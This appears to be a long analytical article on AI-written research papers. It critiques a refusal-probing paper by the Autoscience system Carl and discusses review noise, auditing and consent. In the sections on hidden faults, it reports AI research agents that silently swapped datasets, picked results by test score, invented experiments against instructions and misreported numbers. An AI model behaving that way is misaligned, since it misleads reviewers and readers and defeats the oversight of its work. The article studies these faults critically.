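Workshop decisions could be more consistent than this or less. Reviewers at ICBINB disagreed sharply on at least one paper, the one on crop pests, which got a 7 from one reviewer, as high as any score The AI Scientist received, and a 3 from another. With different reviewers it might have scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana AI would have reported two successes out of three. Carl's rejected paper may likewise have been as good as the accepted ones.

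Noise in reviewing also favours anyone who submits a lot of papers. If a committee accepts 17 percent of the papers that another committee would reject, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten such papers is about 84 percent (1 − 0.83¹⁰, again assuming independence). A single acceptance therefore means less the more papers someone has submitted, and AI systems can write papers far faster than people. There is no sign that either company took advantage of this in 2025. Sakana AI submitted only three papers, all to ICBINB, and Autoscience has reported submitting five, the four early papers and the full-length one.

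## What Carl's full-length paper claimed and how it was checked

Acceptance rates and reviewers' scores are only indirect evidence of the quality of Carl's research. The more direct evidence is mainly the full-length paper, *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, because the coverage doesn't report what the four early papers found. At least one of those was probably on a similar subject. The full-length paper's abstract gives the question, the method and the main results, but omits the models, the data, the number of test requests and the share that the models refused.

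Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as one for help forging a prescription. Carl's paper is about when a refusal becomes settled, and whether it depends on surface cues, such as an alarming word, or on a deeper representation of what the user wants.

### Hidden states and the probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer produces a hidden state, a list of typically a few thousand numbers that serves as the model's working record of the text so far. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to score every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

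A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to see what information those states contain. To build one for refusals, a researcher gives the model many requests, records a hidden state for each, and notes whether the model refused. They then fit the probe to some of these examples and test it on the rest, which are called held-out data.

Carl's probe was a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is:

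p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *h* is the hidden state at the first token of the answer, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. The term *w·h* is the total after multiplying each number in *h* by its weight. The constant *b* shifts this total up or down, *e* is about 2.718, and *p* is the estimated probability that the model will refuse. After the shift, a total of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, 2 gives 88 percent and −2 gives 12 percent. Training sets *w* and *b* so that *p* is high for requests the model refused and low for those it answered.

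Testing on held-out data is essential because even a probe this simple can memorise its training examples. If the hidden state has 3,000 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit 1,000 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random.

The paper gives the probe's accuracy on held-out requests as 93.1 percent. According to the abstract, changing the hidden states could also flip the model's decision.

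### Reading the 93.1 percent

How good 93.1 percent is depends on how many of the test requests the model refused. A rule that always predicts refusal, without looking at anything, does better the more common refusals are:

| Share of test requests refused | Accuracy of always predicting refusal | Share of that rule's errors the probe removes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 86% |
| 75% | 75% | 72% |
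| 90% | 90% | 31% |
| 93% | 93% | 1% |

If the model refused half of the requests, the probe's 6.9 errors per hundred are clear evidence that it detected a difference between refused and answered requests. If the model refused 90 percent, that error rate is only a modest improvement on always guessing refusal, which would make 10 errors per hundred. The probe could have achieved it by recognising every refusal but only 31 percent of the requests that the model answered.

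The even split is more likely, because researchers who study refusal commonly use a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) did this shortly before Carl's paper. But this is a guess about Carl's data, since the abstract leaves out the number that would settle it.

The size of the test set matters less, because either 200 or 2,000 held-out requests would give a precise enough estimate for a workshop paper. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 90 to 97 percent with 200 requests, and from about 92 to 94 percent with 2,000.

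Carl's figure can also be compared with how well models predict their own refusals when asked. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil had four leading models predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. The models' sensitivity (d′) was between 2.4 and 3.5. This is the distance, in standard deviations, between the signals for requests a model will refuse and those it will answer. If a model refuses half the requests and its predictions aren't biased either way, their accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve lying below x standard deviations above its mean. Under those conditions, Gondil's range corresponds to an accuracy of about 88 to 96 percent. Carl's figure falls within that range and corresponds to a d′ of about 3.

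This suggests that refusals are fairly easy to predict by several methods, though it doesn't show that Carl's probe was redundant, because the models and requests were different. Gondil also found that sensitivity dropped substantially for requests near the boundary of what a model will accept. A test set of blatantly harmful and plainly innocent requests would therefore make almost any predictor, including Carl's, look better than it is.

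### The decision or the request

A probe that predicts refusals may be detecting the harmfulness of the request rather than a decision to refuse. Either one usually leads to the same prediction.

Suppose half the test requests are harmful, and the model refuses 95 percent of those and answers 95 percent of the harmless ones. A probe that recognised harmful requests perfectly but contained no information about the model's decision would still be right 95 percent of the time, which is better than Carl's probe. Only the other 5 percent of requests, where the model refuses something harmless or answers something harmful, can distinguish the two explanations.

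Such a probe is also easy to build. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) shows that text is separated by meaning in a model's hidden states, clearly enough for a linear classifier to tell one domain from another. A probe trained on questions about weapons and questions about cooking could do very well by learning the topic.

One remedy is to compare the probe with a predictor based on the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison, and for one model, Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's advantage was only 2.2 percentage points. That study contrasts declining a question with answering it wrongly, which is a different kind of refusal from the one Carl examined, but it shows that a probe that seems to perform well can add little to a prompt-based predictor. Carl's abstract mentions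 no such baseline.

The place where Carl looked allows a second shortcut, because chat models tend to open their refusals in the same way. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), all 300 refusals by one model began with "I'm" and none of its 180 compliant answers began with "I", so the first token alone was enough to separate the two groups.

A linear probe is well suited to picking this up. Leaving aside some rescaling, a model's score for a possible next token *t* is *u*ₜ·*h*, where *u*ₜ is the model's own list of weights for that token. The amount by which it favours "I" over "Sure" is therefore

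(u_I − u_Sure)·h

which has the same form as the *w·h* in Carl's probe. If Carl used the last layer, the probe could have done well just by rediscovering how the model picks its opening word. Predicting a refusal that way is a bit like predicting that a letter is a rejection because it starts with "We regret". The result would be more interesting at an earlier layer, but the abstract doesn't specify which one Carl used.

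The intervention partly addresses this concern. If changing the hidden state changes the outcome, the signal the probe found plays some part in refusing. But the model's assessment of whether a request is harmful also affects whether it refuses, so changing that assessment should flip decisions too. A changed outcome therefore doesn't show which signal the probe found.

A later paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compares hidden states at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the formatting tokens that follow, just before the answer. The earlier states mostly reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later ones whether the model will refuse. This helps Carl's case, since the first token of the answer is at or next to the position where the refusal signal is clearest. The finding came from comparing requests where harmfulness and refusal did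 not coincide, and nothing in Carl's abstract indicates that Carl made this comparison.

Careful studies also compare the chosen intervention with random ones, because a big enough disturbance can change almost anything a model does. *EmoRSS* (2026) reports larger effects on refusal than its random controls. The study of small models found clear causal effects in two models and only suggestive ones in Llama, where the probe had added little. Carl's abstract claims that the interventions "decisively flip" decisions but gives neither a success rate nor a control.

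It is also unclear what counted as a flip. A reply can open like a refusal and then help anyway, or open helpfully and then refuse. The study of audio models keeps its first-token scores separate from its judgements of whole replies because control over one doesn't guarantee control over the other.

### How new the finding was

Carl's abstract describes the formation of refusal decisions as "underexplored". That was hard to defend by 2025.

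In the best-known earlier work, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a model's hidden states mediates refusal, as *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* explains. A direction is a pattern across the numbers in a hidden state. The model refuses when this pattern is present but not when it is absent. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* takes the direction from the final token of the prompt template, just before the answer starts.

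The weights *w* in Carl's probe also define a direction, and Carl measured it at almost the same place as Arditi's group did. Carl's abstract reports two main findings, that the hidden state around the start of the answer can predict a refusal and that changing this state changes the outcome. Arditi's group had already made the second claim as well, so both findings largely repeat what was known.

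Other groups were publishing on related questions at about the same time. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, showed that a model's hidden states can predict what it will do, including some safety failures, before it generates anything. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports that hidden states encode attributes of the whole response to come. The programme for ICLR's 2025 workshop *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* includes a poster on improving how models represent refusal and another on exploiting refusal mechanisms.

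Independent research supports the paper's central result, so it is probably true. But researchers could have predicted the result from the previous year's literature, which makes it weak evidence that an AI system can discover things. The paper can fairly be described as a small extension of known work, of a kind that human students often bring to workshops. Carl may well have been the first to run this exact probe on this exact data. It is unclear from the abstract whether the full text credits Arditi's group.

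The paper's method also doesn't match its question. Carl set out to pinpoint when refusal signals emerge, but the abstract describes measurements at a single position. A probe that works at the first token of the answer shows that the signal is present by then, but it might have emerged much earlier, as Ashok and May's results suggest. Distinguishing surface cues from deeper understanding would also require requests in which the two conflict, such as a programmer's harmless question about how to kill a process.

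### What later research found

Later work has mostly supported the idea that a chat model's first token indicates whether it will refuse. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) shows that the first generated token is enough to classify the type of response, including refusals, so an operator could cut off boilerplate replies early and save computing power.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* finds that refusal develops as the model processes the prompt, not only at the final position before the output. A detector that follows this development across several layers catches more attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Hildebrandt and colleagues had already examined six models and argued that refusal is nonlinear, which would limit what any linear probe can capture. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks hidden states down into finer features and finds that those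 related to refusal help linear probes handle adversarial requests unlike their training data. Carl's held-out requests may have been much like the training requests, in which case 93.1 percent would overstate how well the probe works on other requests.

The biggest change concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) starts from the premise that an ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse before its first token, much as Carl's paper suggests. This doesn't hold for the four open-source reasoning models it examines, because their chain of thought influences whether they refuse.

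To find out where reasoning models refuse, the researchers cut each chain of thought into sentences. They had the model continue ten times from the prompt alone, ten times from the prompt plus the first sentence, and so on, and scored the results. In models that had learned from another model's outputs, small differences in the opening sentence could determine whether the model refused. The researchers picked requests whose outcome varied with the reasoning, so *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* describes close calls better than typical requests. But comparing successive points is the right way to find out when something happens, and Carl's abstract doesn't include that comparison.

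### Autoscience's own checks

Autoscience said it had verified Carl's work before submitting it. AI News lists the checks:

- Staff reviewed every line of Carl's code and reran the experiments.
- They evaluated whether Carl's ideas were new.
- They checked for plagiarism and for faulty citations.
- Researchers from institutions including MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, verified the research at a hackathon.

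These checks are more than many human authors do for a workshop paper. But the list dates from Autoscience's first announcement, and Buntz doesn't mention any checks on the full-length paper. AI News describes the listed checks as steps Autoscience took before submitting any research, so the company probably repeated at least some of them for that paper.

Reviewing the code and rerunning the experiments are the most valuable checks, but also the hardest for outsiders to confirm. AI News writes that the reruns ensured the findings were valid and "not coincidental anomalies", which claims too much, because running the same code on the same data should give the same answer even when that answer is wrong. For instance, if near-identical requests had ended up in both the training and the test data, Carl's probe would score too high every time. A careful reviewer might catch that in the code, and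 testing the probe on new requests would be an even better check. Outsiders would need the code and data to do either, and Carl is closed-source.

Anyone can check the novelty of the main idea, because the abstract and the earlier literature are public. On that evidence, Autoscience's conclusion that Carl's ideas were new contributions holds only in a narrow sense. Anyone with the full text can also easily check for plagiarism and bad references.

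The hackathon is the most vaguely described check, though it sounds like the most independent. AI News names universities but no researchers. It doesn't report which papers they examined, how long they had, who organised the event, or whether they reran experiments or just read the manuscripts. Without those details, readers can't tell whether this was a serious replication. A short signed statement from the participants would have been more useful than the names of their universities.

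Sakana AI made outside scrutiny easier by putting its three papers online with its own researchers' critical reviews and inline comments, and inviting readers to judge the papers for themselves. Autoscience deserves some credit for publishing unflattering reviews of its early papers, but reviews give a few readers' opinions of a manuscript and can't replace the code.

A sceptic could try the full-length paper's experiment without Autoscience's help, using an openly available model, some requests and a modest amount of computing. But without knowing which model and requests Carl used, someone who got a different result, such as 85 or 98 percent, couldn't tell whether Carl had made a mistake. Cowan told Buntz that systems like his might one day help peer review by reproducing results at scale, "something human reviewers often lack time for". Carl's paper would be an easy one to start with if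 Autoscience released the code and data.

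## Whether reviewers can catch unsound AI-written research

The acceptance of Carl's papers is evidence that the research was sound only if reviewers reject unsound papers more often than sound ones. They probably do when a fault is visible in the manuscript, but experiments on other AI research systems show that they often produce faults the manuscript doesn't reveal.

### Sound, new and plausible

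A paper is plausible if its account is consistent and its results look like what such an experiment would produce. It is new if nobody has reported the finding before. It is sound if the authors did what they describe and the evidence supports their conclusions.

Reviewers who read only the manuscript can judge plausibility well, novelty if they know the literature, and soundness only in part. A specialist could have noticed that Carl's full-length paper overlapped with earlier work on refusal, but could not have told from the manuscript whether test data had leaked into the training data, because checking that requires Carl's files.

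### The test with impossible scores

Luo and colleagues looked for hidden faults of this kind in two open-source systems. One was Agent Laboratory, which the chip maker AMD developed with Johns Hopkins University. The other was the second version of The AI Scientist, which produced Sakana AI's workshop papers. They ran it with OpenAI's o3-mini in place of a coding model that Anthropic had retired.

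The researchers invented a puzzle so that neither system could rely on memorised answers. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop and test a method for learning the rule from examples, then write a paper.

Luo and colleagues then randomly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels without telling the systems. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on every flipped label, so the highest legitimate score was 80 or 70 percent, respectively.

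In 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported scores of 100 percent three times and 97.48 percent once. (Undark gives the lower figure as 95.) In those four runs, and in a fifth that scored 80.3 percent, just over its ceiling, the system had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset. Made-up data needn't contain flipped labels, so a perfect score is possible. Some of the papers didn't mention the substitution.

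Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs. In one, it used a subset of the data and reported 71 percent, above the ceiling of 70 percent. In the other, it used a dataset of its own and reported 66 percent. Neither paper disclosed the change. The 66 percent result is more worrying because it was below the ceiling, so even a reader who knew about the flipped labels would have seen nothing odd in it.

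The researchers designed this experiment to catch training on the test data, which neither system did. According to its logs, Agent Laboratory invented the dataset to make training or prototyping faster. This looks like a shortcut that the system left out of the paper rather than an attempt to deceive, but the paper is equally misleading either way.

### Choosing the result that looks best

Machine learning researchers normally compare methods on validation data and use the test data once, at the end. If they choose the method with the best test score instead, part of that score is luck.

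To see whether the two systems did this, Luo and colleagues gave each one sets of five finished experiments to choose from. At first, the experiments ranked the same on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then reversed the test scores and left the others alone. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

| Experiment chosen | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, test scores reversed | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed |
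|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 82% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 0% | 49% | 1% | 10% |

Both systems were influenced by the test scores, The AI Scientist much more so.

Suppose a system tries 20 worthless methods, each guessing at random on 500 two-choice test items. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above 50 percent, or roughly 54 percent. A paper that reported only this method would seem to describe a small discovery without containing a false number.

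The AI Scientist also tended to pick easy datasets. When it could see the best previous scores on 20 datasets, 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest group, versus 18 percent when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. The researchers found no sign that either system deliberately chose flattering measures of success.

### How much the manuscript gives away

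Luo and colleagues then built a detector with a Google language model to find four faults: choosing unsuitable datasets, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after the fact. For each fault, they tested it on 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Where a fault was rare or absent in the systems' own work, they inserted it by hand.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
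|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Clean projects flagged | 44% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the detector did about as well as a coin toss. If half of all papers have a fault, the chance that a paper it passes is free of that fault is

0.557 / (0.557 + 0.530) ≈ 0.51

where 0.557 is the share of clean projects that it passes and 0.530 the share of faulty ones. So a pass tells the reader almost nothing. With logs and code, the same calculation gives about 76 percent, which is useful but far from conclusive.

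The detector was a 2025 language model, and human experts might do better, particularly with a result as suspicious as 100 percent, so I don't expect the 51 percent to apply to them exactly. But an expert can't see an undisclosed change of dataset in a PDF either, so the main conclusion probably still applies.

### What one system's makers found in its papers

Developers can compare a paper with everything their system did, and a University of Tokyo team has published its findings from doing so. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve on the method, and writes up the result. The team generated six manuscripts from each of three published papers and picked the best from each set. An automated reviewer gave these three an average of 5.75 out of 10, compared with 2.75 for three papers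 by The AI Scientist.

The team then checked the three papers against the code and results. None cited a non-existent work or used test data improperly, but the papers contained irrelevant citations and claims that the figures didn't support. At least two also described additional experiments the system never ran, even though the team had explicitly told it not to do this. The invented experiments were in the supporting analyses, not the main results, and Miyai and colleagues note that even human reviewers might miss them there.

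When an automated reviewer complained during development that a paper had too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one component at a time), the system often invented some, and the paper's score went up. Telling the system not to invent data wasn't enough. Giving it the real results in a clear, structured form helped more, but it still invented some data.

Another fault was in the code. One task was to distinguish images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones, and the standard test program processes the two kinds in separate batches. The system often wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics for its whole batch. Since every image in a batch was of the same kind, those statistics revealed part of the answer. According to the team, an expert who read the code would spot the problem at once, but someone who only reran it would get the same inflated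 result.

For one of the three published papers, some rejected manuscripts had higher automated scores (6.25 and 6.5) than the chosen one (6), even though they contained more invented numbers and claims. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting a paper can raise AI reviewers' scores without improving the science.

Yamada and colleagues at Sakana AI write that their system, The AI Scientist, occasionally invents entire results, and they recommend against taking its scientific content at face value.

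### Borrowed ideas

Novelty should be easier for reviewers to judge, since earlier papers are public. Software can find copied wording fairly easily, but a borrowed idea in new wording is much harder to detect. Luo and colleagues cite research by Gupta and Pruthi showing that AI systems can plagiarise skilfully enough to get past the usual detectors.

An idea can also seem more original than it turns out to be. In a study by Si and colleagues, experts judged language models' research ideas more novel than human ones, though less feasible. In a follow-up, most of that apparent novelty disappeared once researchers had carried out the ideas.

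The systems' own novelty checks are weak too. Jr. AI Scientist searches an online database for similar papers, a method its makers call fragile and incomplete. Reviewers who know the field well are probably still the best safeguard here, although Carl's full-length paper got past them.

### Newer models

The systems in these studies ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. The best recent evidence comes from *Into the Unknown* by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026). They asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to 15 of the scientists' own papers. Nine AI agents then attempted all 15 follow-ups. They had no time limit and could see the grading conditions.

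Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check, which required a paper to meet every condition for honest reporting. Ninety papers didn't match their code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 reported work that the agent hadn't done. No paper met all the conditions its scientist had set for a successful follow-up.

Later models clearly did better. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 failed the integrity check on every paper, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 4 of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and GPT-6 Astra on 11. The best agent still failed about one time in four, but its result would have been surprising a year or so earlier.

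The check was also strict, and some failures were small. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published judgments and found cases such as a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when there had been nine. I suspect a similar audit of human laboratories would find many similar errors.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They found 53 reported results without proper support, 47 of which used numbers that were in the agent's files but referred to something else. In one paper, the score reported for the new method came from the method it was supposed to beat. Another paper reported a cost multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching entry in the files recorded that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Invented numbers seem to have become rarer than misattributed ones, though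 the trend is uncertain because the earlier studies measured different things.

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the 135 papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest, so self-grading probably doesn't explain the ranking, but the pass rates depend heavily on which model is the judge.

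Agents also still misread their own results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which examines records of earlier agent runs, reports that in a contest to train a language model faster, only 16 percent of the experiments agents took to be improvements actually beat the best result so far. In chip design, the figure was 29 percent. Later experiments in the training contest built on 91 percent of these supposed improvements. Selective reporting also persists in some cases. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that agents doing data analysis sometimes selected results strongly while stating that they hadn't, and at other times didn't select at all.

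AI systems can be designed to make fewer unsupported claims. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that ties every claim to a log entry, a source or a piece of code as it writes. The team audited 75 papers by this system and four others. Among the other four, the lowest share of papers with a reproducible main score was 42 percent, and the highest share of invented references was 21 percent. For ScientistOne, the team reproduced all 12 main scores and found that all 337 references were real. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, likewise found fewer mismatches between claims and evidence in their own system than in three others. Both teams were auditing their own systems.

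### "Human papers have errors too"

Human researchers make errors too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used software to recompute about 250,000 statistical results in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Human researchers also publish their successes and leave failed experiments unpublished, and AI systems learn from the resulting literature. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI systems could make this bias worse, because an AI scientist can go through hundreds or thousands of hypotheses before anyone corrects the record.

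If reviewers also miss errors in human papers, that is a good reason not to hold AI papers to a standard that human papers don't meet. But acceptance is then weak evidence that a paper is sound, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

Peer review was not generally meant to detect fabrication. Reviewers assume that authors ran the experiments they describe, which is usually reasonable because human authors were present and would risk their careers by lying. When an AI system does the work, there may have been no person present, so someone has to look at the code and results before the usual trust makes sense.

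Autoscience's staff checked Carl's work. Their checks and the independent research on refusal are better evidence that Carl's results are sound than the workshop's acceptance is.

### Auditing logs and code

AI systems can keep a record of everything they do, which is a big advantage over human researchers, few of whom could provide anything comparable. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing an AI scientist's reasoning, intermediate data and code so that others can check for mistakes or fraud.

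Luo and colleagues propose that journals and conferences require anyone who submits AI-generated research to include the complete logs and code, and that they audit them. Shah made the same argument to Undark.

I think the proposal is right in principle, since the detector's results improved so much with logs and code. But the records would have to cover every run, because a log of one successful run can't show how many others failed or which projects a person stopped. Luo and colleagues also warn that their method may miss faults that leave no trace in the logs.

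An automated audit takes fairly little computer time. Grading the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* took about 63 hours, or 28 minutes per paper, while producing each one took more than 14 hours. But large files can interfere with an audit. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their own checking program on the same papers, 15 exceeded its time limit and another 16 were too big for the available storage.

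False alarms would add to reviewers' work. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 submissions contain a serious fault. At the rates Luo and colleagues measured when their detector had logs and code, it would flag 78 of those 100 papers and 270 of the other 900. Reviewers would have to investigate 348 papers, and more than three quarters of the flags would be wrong. Newer auditors may be better, but they still raise false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a follow-up of 20 warnings about code that had counted as correct. Tests confirmed a discrepancy in 2 cases, found none in 9, and couldn't settle the other 9.

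Reviewers can't realistically check everything by hand. The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program could process contained an average of 147 numerical claims each. In their labelled sample, the program certified about 23 percent of claims, and about 92 percent of those certifications were correct. At that rate, about 113 claims per paper would remain. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each, checking them would take nearly four hours, not counting the time needed to judge whether the experiment made sense. Most of the uncertified claims were fine, so a venue couldn't reject papers just for having many of them.

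A sensible compromise would be for authors to do most of this work. They could link every number in a paper to the run that produced it, as ScientistOne's design already allows. Reviewers could then check a few at random. If a tenth of a paper's numbers were wrong, checking 20 would find at least one error about 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). That would take 40 minutes at the same speed, which is a lot to ask for a two-page workshop paper but reasonable for a main-track paper.

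Audits depend on the venue knowing which papers need them. Reviewers who don't know that a system like Carl wrote a paper have no reason to ask for the system's logs.

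## Consent, disclosure and authorship

In early 2025, Autoscience and Sakana AI both submitted AI-written papers to ICLR workshops. Undark reports that Carl's reviewers didn't know the author was an AI system. Sakana AI had arranged its test of The AI Scientist with the conference organizers, so its reviewers knew they might get an AI-written paper.

### Sakana AI's protocol

Before submitting anything, Sakana AI got permission from ICLR's leadership and the organisers of the ICBINB workshop. Its academic partners also obtained approval from the University of British Columbia's institutional review board, which vets research on people. This was appropriate because the reviewers' judgements were the data. Everyone agreed in advance that Sakana AI would withdraw the papers after review and that the papers would never appear on the public pages of OpenReview, ICLR's submission site.

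The organisers then told reviewers in ICBINB's *Reviewer guidelines* that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated and that ICLR's workshop chairs had approved the experiment. Reviewers who preferred not to review such papers could email the organisers by 11 February and get different ones if necessary. Reviews were due on 28 February.

The organisers described getting an AI-generated paper as "possible, though unlikely". For a reviewer with three randomly assigned papers, the chance of at least one was

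1 − (40 × 39 × 38) / (43 × 42 × 41) ≈ 0.20

so it wasn't all that unlikely, and the opportunity to opt out was worth having.

The team's technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), is inconsistent about when the reviewers were told of the experiment. One sentence states that they were told only after peer review, but elsewhere the team describes warning them beforehand and letting them opt out. The organisers' guidelines set a deadline for opting out, so the reviewers must have been warned beforehand. The team also asked the reviewers of its best paper for permission to print their reviews. Two agreed and the third didn't reply, so the report includes only two reviews.

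This protocol made the test slightly less realistic. Reviewers who know that a few submissions are machine-written may read every paper with more suspicion. If the most hostile reviewers opted out, the rest may have been kinder than average. Neither effect seems large enough to explain the scores.

### What Autoscience told the organisers

AI News, Buntz and Undark don't report whether Autoscience told anyone at ICLR before submitting Carl's papers. The few clues are inconclusive.

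Sakana AI prominently mentioned that it had permission, and Autoscience would have had good reason to do the same if it had permission too. Instead, AI News presents the withdrawal as a way to avoid "unnecessary controversy" while conferences worked out their rules. That sounds more like a decision Autoscience made afterwards than a plan it had agreed with the organisers.

In a footnote to its announcement, Sakana AI compares its project with Autoscience's but doesn't accuse Autoscience of acting without permission. The differences it lists are the human help and the easier track. The announcement also endorses submitting small samples of AI-generated research "provided one has permission from those managing such processes". It is unclear whether this was aimed at Autoscience.

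It seems more likely than not that Autoscience had no arrangement like Sakana AI's, but it could have told individual organisers informally. The workshops' own records would be much better evidence than what the company left out of its publicity.

Autoscience's explanation that conferences had no rules yet is only partly right. ICBINB's guidelines, in a passage taken from ICLR's 2025 guidelines, allowed language models as a general-purpose tool, made authors fully responsible for the output, and ruled out language models as authors. But ICLR had no procedure for a paper that a model had written almost entirely, and did not say whom to tell about one.

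### Whether the reviewers were unpaid testers

The complaint against Autoscience can be set out in four premises:

1. Reviewers volunteer so that a workshop can choose good papers and authors can improve them.
2. Autoscience used their reviews to evaluate and promote a product.
3. The reviewers didn't know this, so they couldn't agree to it.
4. It is wrong to use people's unpaid work for a purpose they haven't agreed to, at least when asking them would have been easy.

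If all four are true, Autoscience wronged the reviewers.

Autoscience wanted credibility, but Cowan also told Buntz that submitting the work contributes to science. Doctoral students want publications for their careers too, and nobody accuses them of exploiting reviewers.

The withdrawal makes this comparison less convincing. A student whose paper is accepted normally presents it, so the workshop gets something in return for the reviewers' time. Autoscience could still announce that its early papers had been accepted, but the workshops lost the papers. Sakana AI also withdrew its papers, but the organisers had known that it would and had decided that the experiment was worth the reviewers' time.

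Sakana AI's test is also the best evidence that Autoscience could easily have asked for permission. Sakana AI got permission from the same conference in the same review season, and the reviewers still didn't know which papers were machine-written.

Researchers sometimes study people without telling them. In studies of hiring discrimination, for example, they send employers fictitious job applications, because employers who knew would behave differently. Ethics boards can approve this when the harm is small and the question can't be answered otherwise. The harm here was small. If three reviewers spent an hour on each of Carl's five known submissions, the total was 15 hours. But researchers normally have to persuade a board of this first, and AI News doesn't mention an ethics board among the checks that Autoscience described.

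A more ambitious defence is that the reviewers had nothing to consent to. Their job is to judge the work, and double-blind review hides who wrote it so that the writer's identity can't influence the judgement. Reviewers already accept that they won't know who wrote a paper. If the source is irrelevant to a paper's quality, reviewers don't need to know it.

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, use similar reasoning about authors' statements on AI use. They write that a reviewer should probably judge a paper's data and analysis rather than mark it down because a master's student collected the data or a postdoc ran the analysis.

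This is a good argument that the reviewers judged Carl's papers fairly, but a weaker one that they had agreed to the task. Someone can judge a paper fairly and still object to spending an evening on a company's product test. A paper's source also has some relevance to its quality, because reviewers normally assume that a person was present when the experiments ran.

Blind review hides authors' identities from reviewers, not from organisers, so Autoscience could have fully disclosed Carl's role to the organisers without revealing it to the reviewers. The organisers could then have refused, warned the reviewers as the ICBINB workshop did, or decided that no warning was necessary.

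The complaint is therefore strongest when it concerns the organisers. If Autoscience didn't tell them, it made a decision about volunteers' time that the organisers should have made. If it did tell them, the workshops are mostly responsible for leaving the reviewers uninformed.

ICML's *LLM Policy* for 2026 has since given authors a comparable choice, allowing them to require that their reviewers work without language models.

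### Whom to tell, and when

Autoscience told AI News that legitimate results belong in the public record, and that who or what created them should not automatically disqualify them. It also said that readers should be able to distinguish purely AI-generated work from human work.

It is sensible to accept sound experiments run by software, since discarding their results would be wasteful. It is also sensible to label the papers, since labeling helps readers identify which ones might have faults typical of AI systems, such as reporting experiments that never happened.

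However, a strict reading of "purely" excludes most papers that involve AI, because people did some of the work. People helped write Carl's first paper and corrected the citations in the others, so under that reading none of them needed a label.

Autoscience's position, as AI News reports it, doesn't cover when to disclose that a paper is AI-generated. A submitter can tell the organisers at submission, the reviewers during review, or readers at publication. The position is consistent with not telling reviewers, as long as readers find out later. Sakana AI wants AI-generated papers to be clearly labelled in public, but it isn't sure about labelling them during review. It asks whether reviewers should first judge the science on its merits, to avoid bias against AI-generated work.

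Leysen and colleagues tested part of that worry in October and November 2026, using AI systems as reviewers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the text of each paper's section on AI use. The new statements ranged from saying that no AI was used to saying that AI had done everything. Those in between described AI help with writing, code and research, or an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments under the authors' supervision. Six AI models then filled in ICLR's review form, producing 23,652 reviews.

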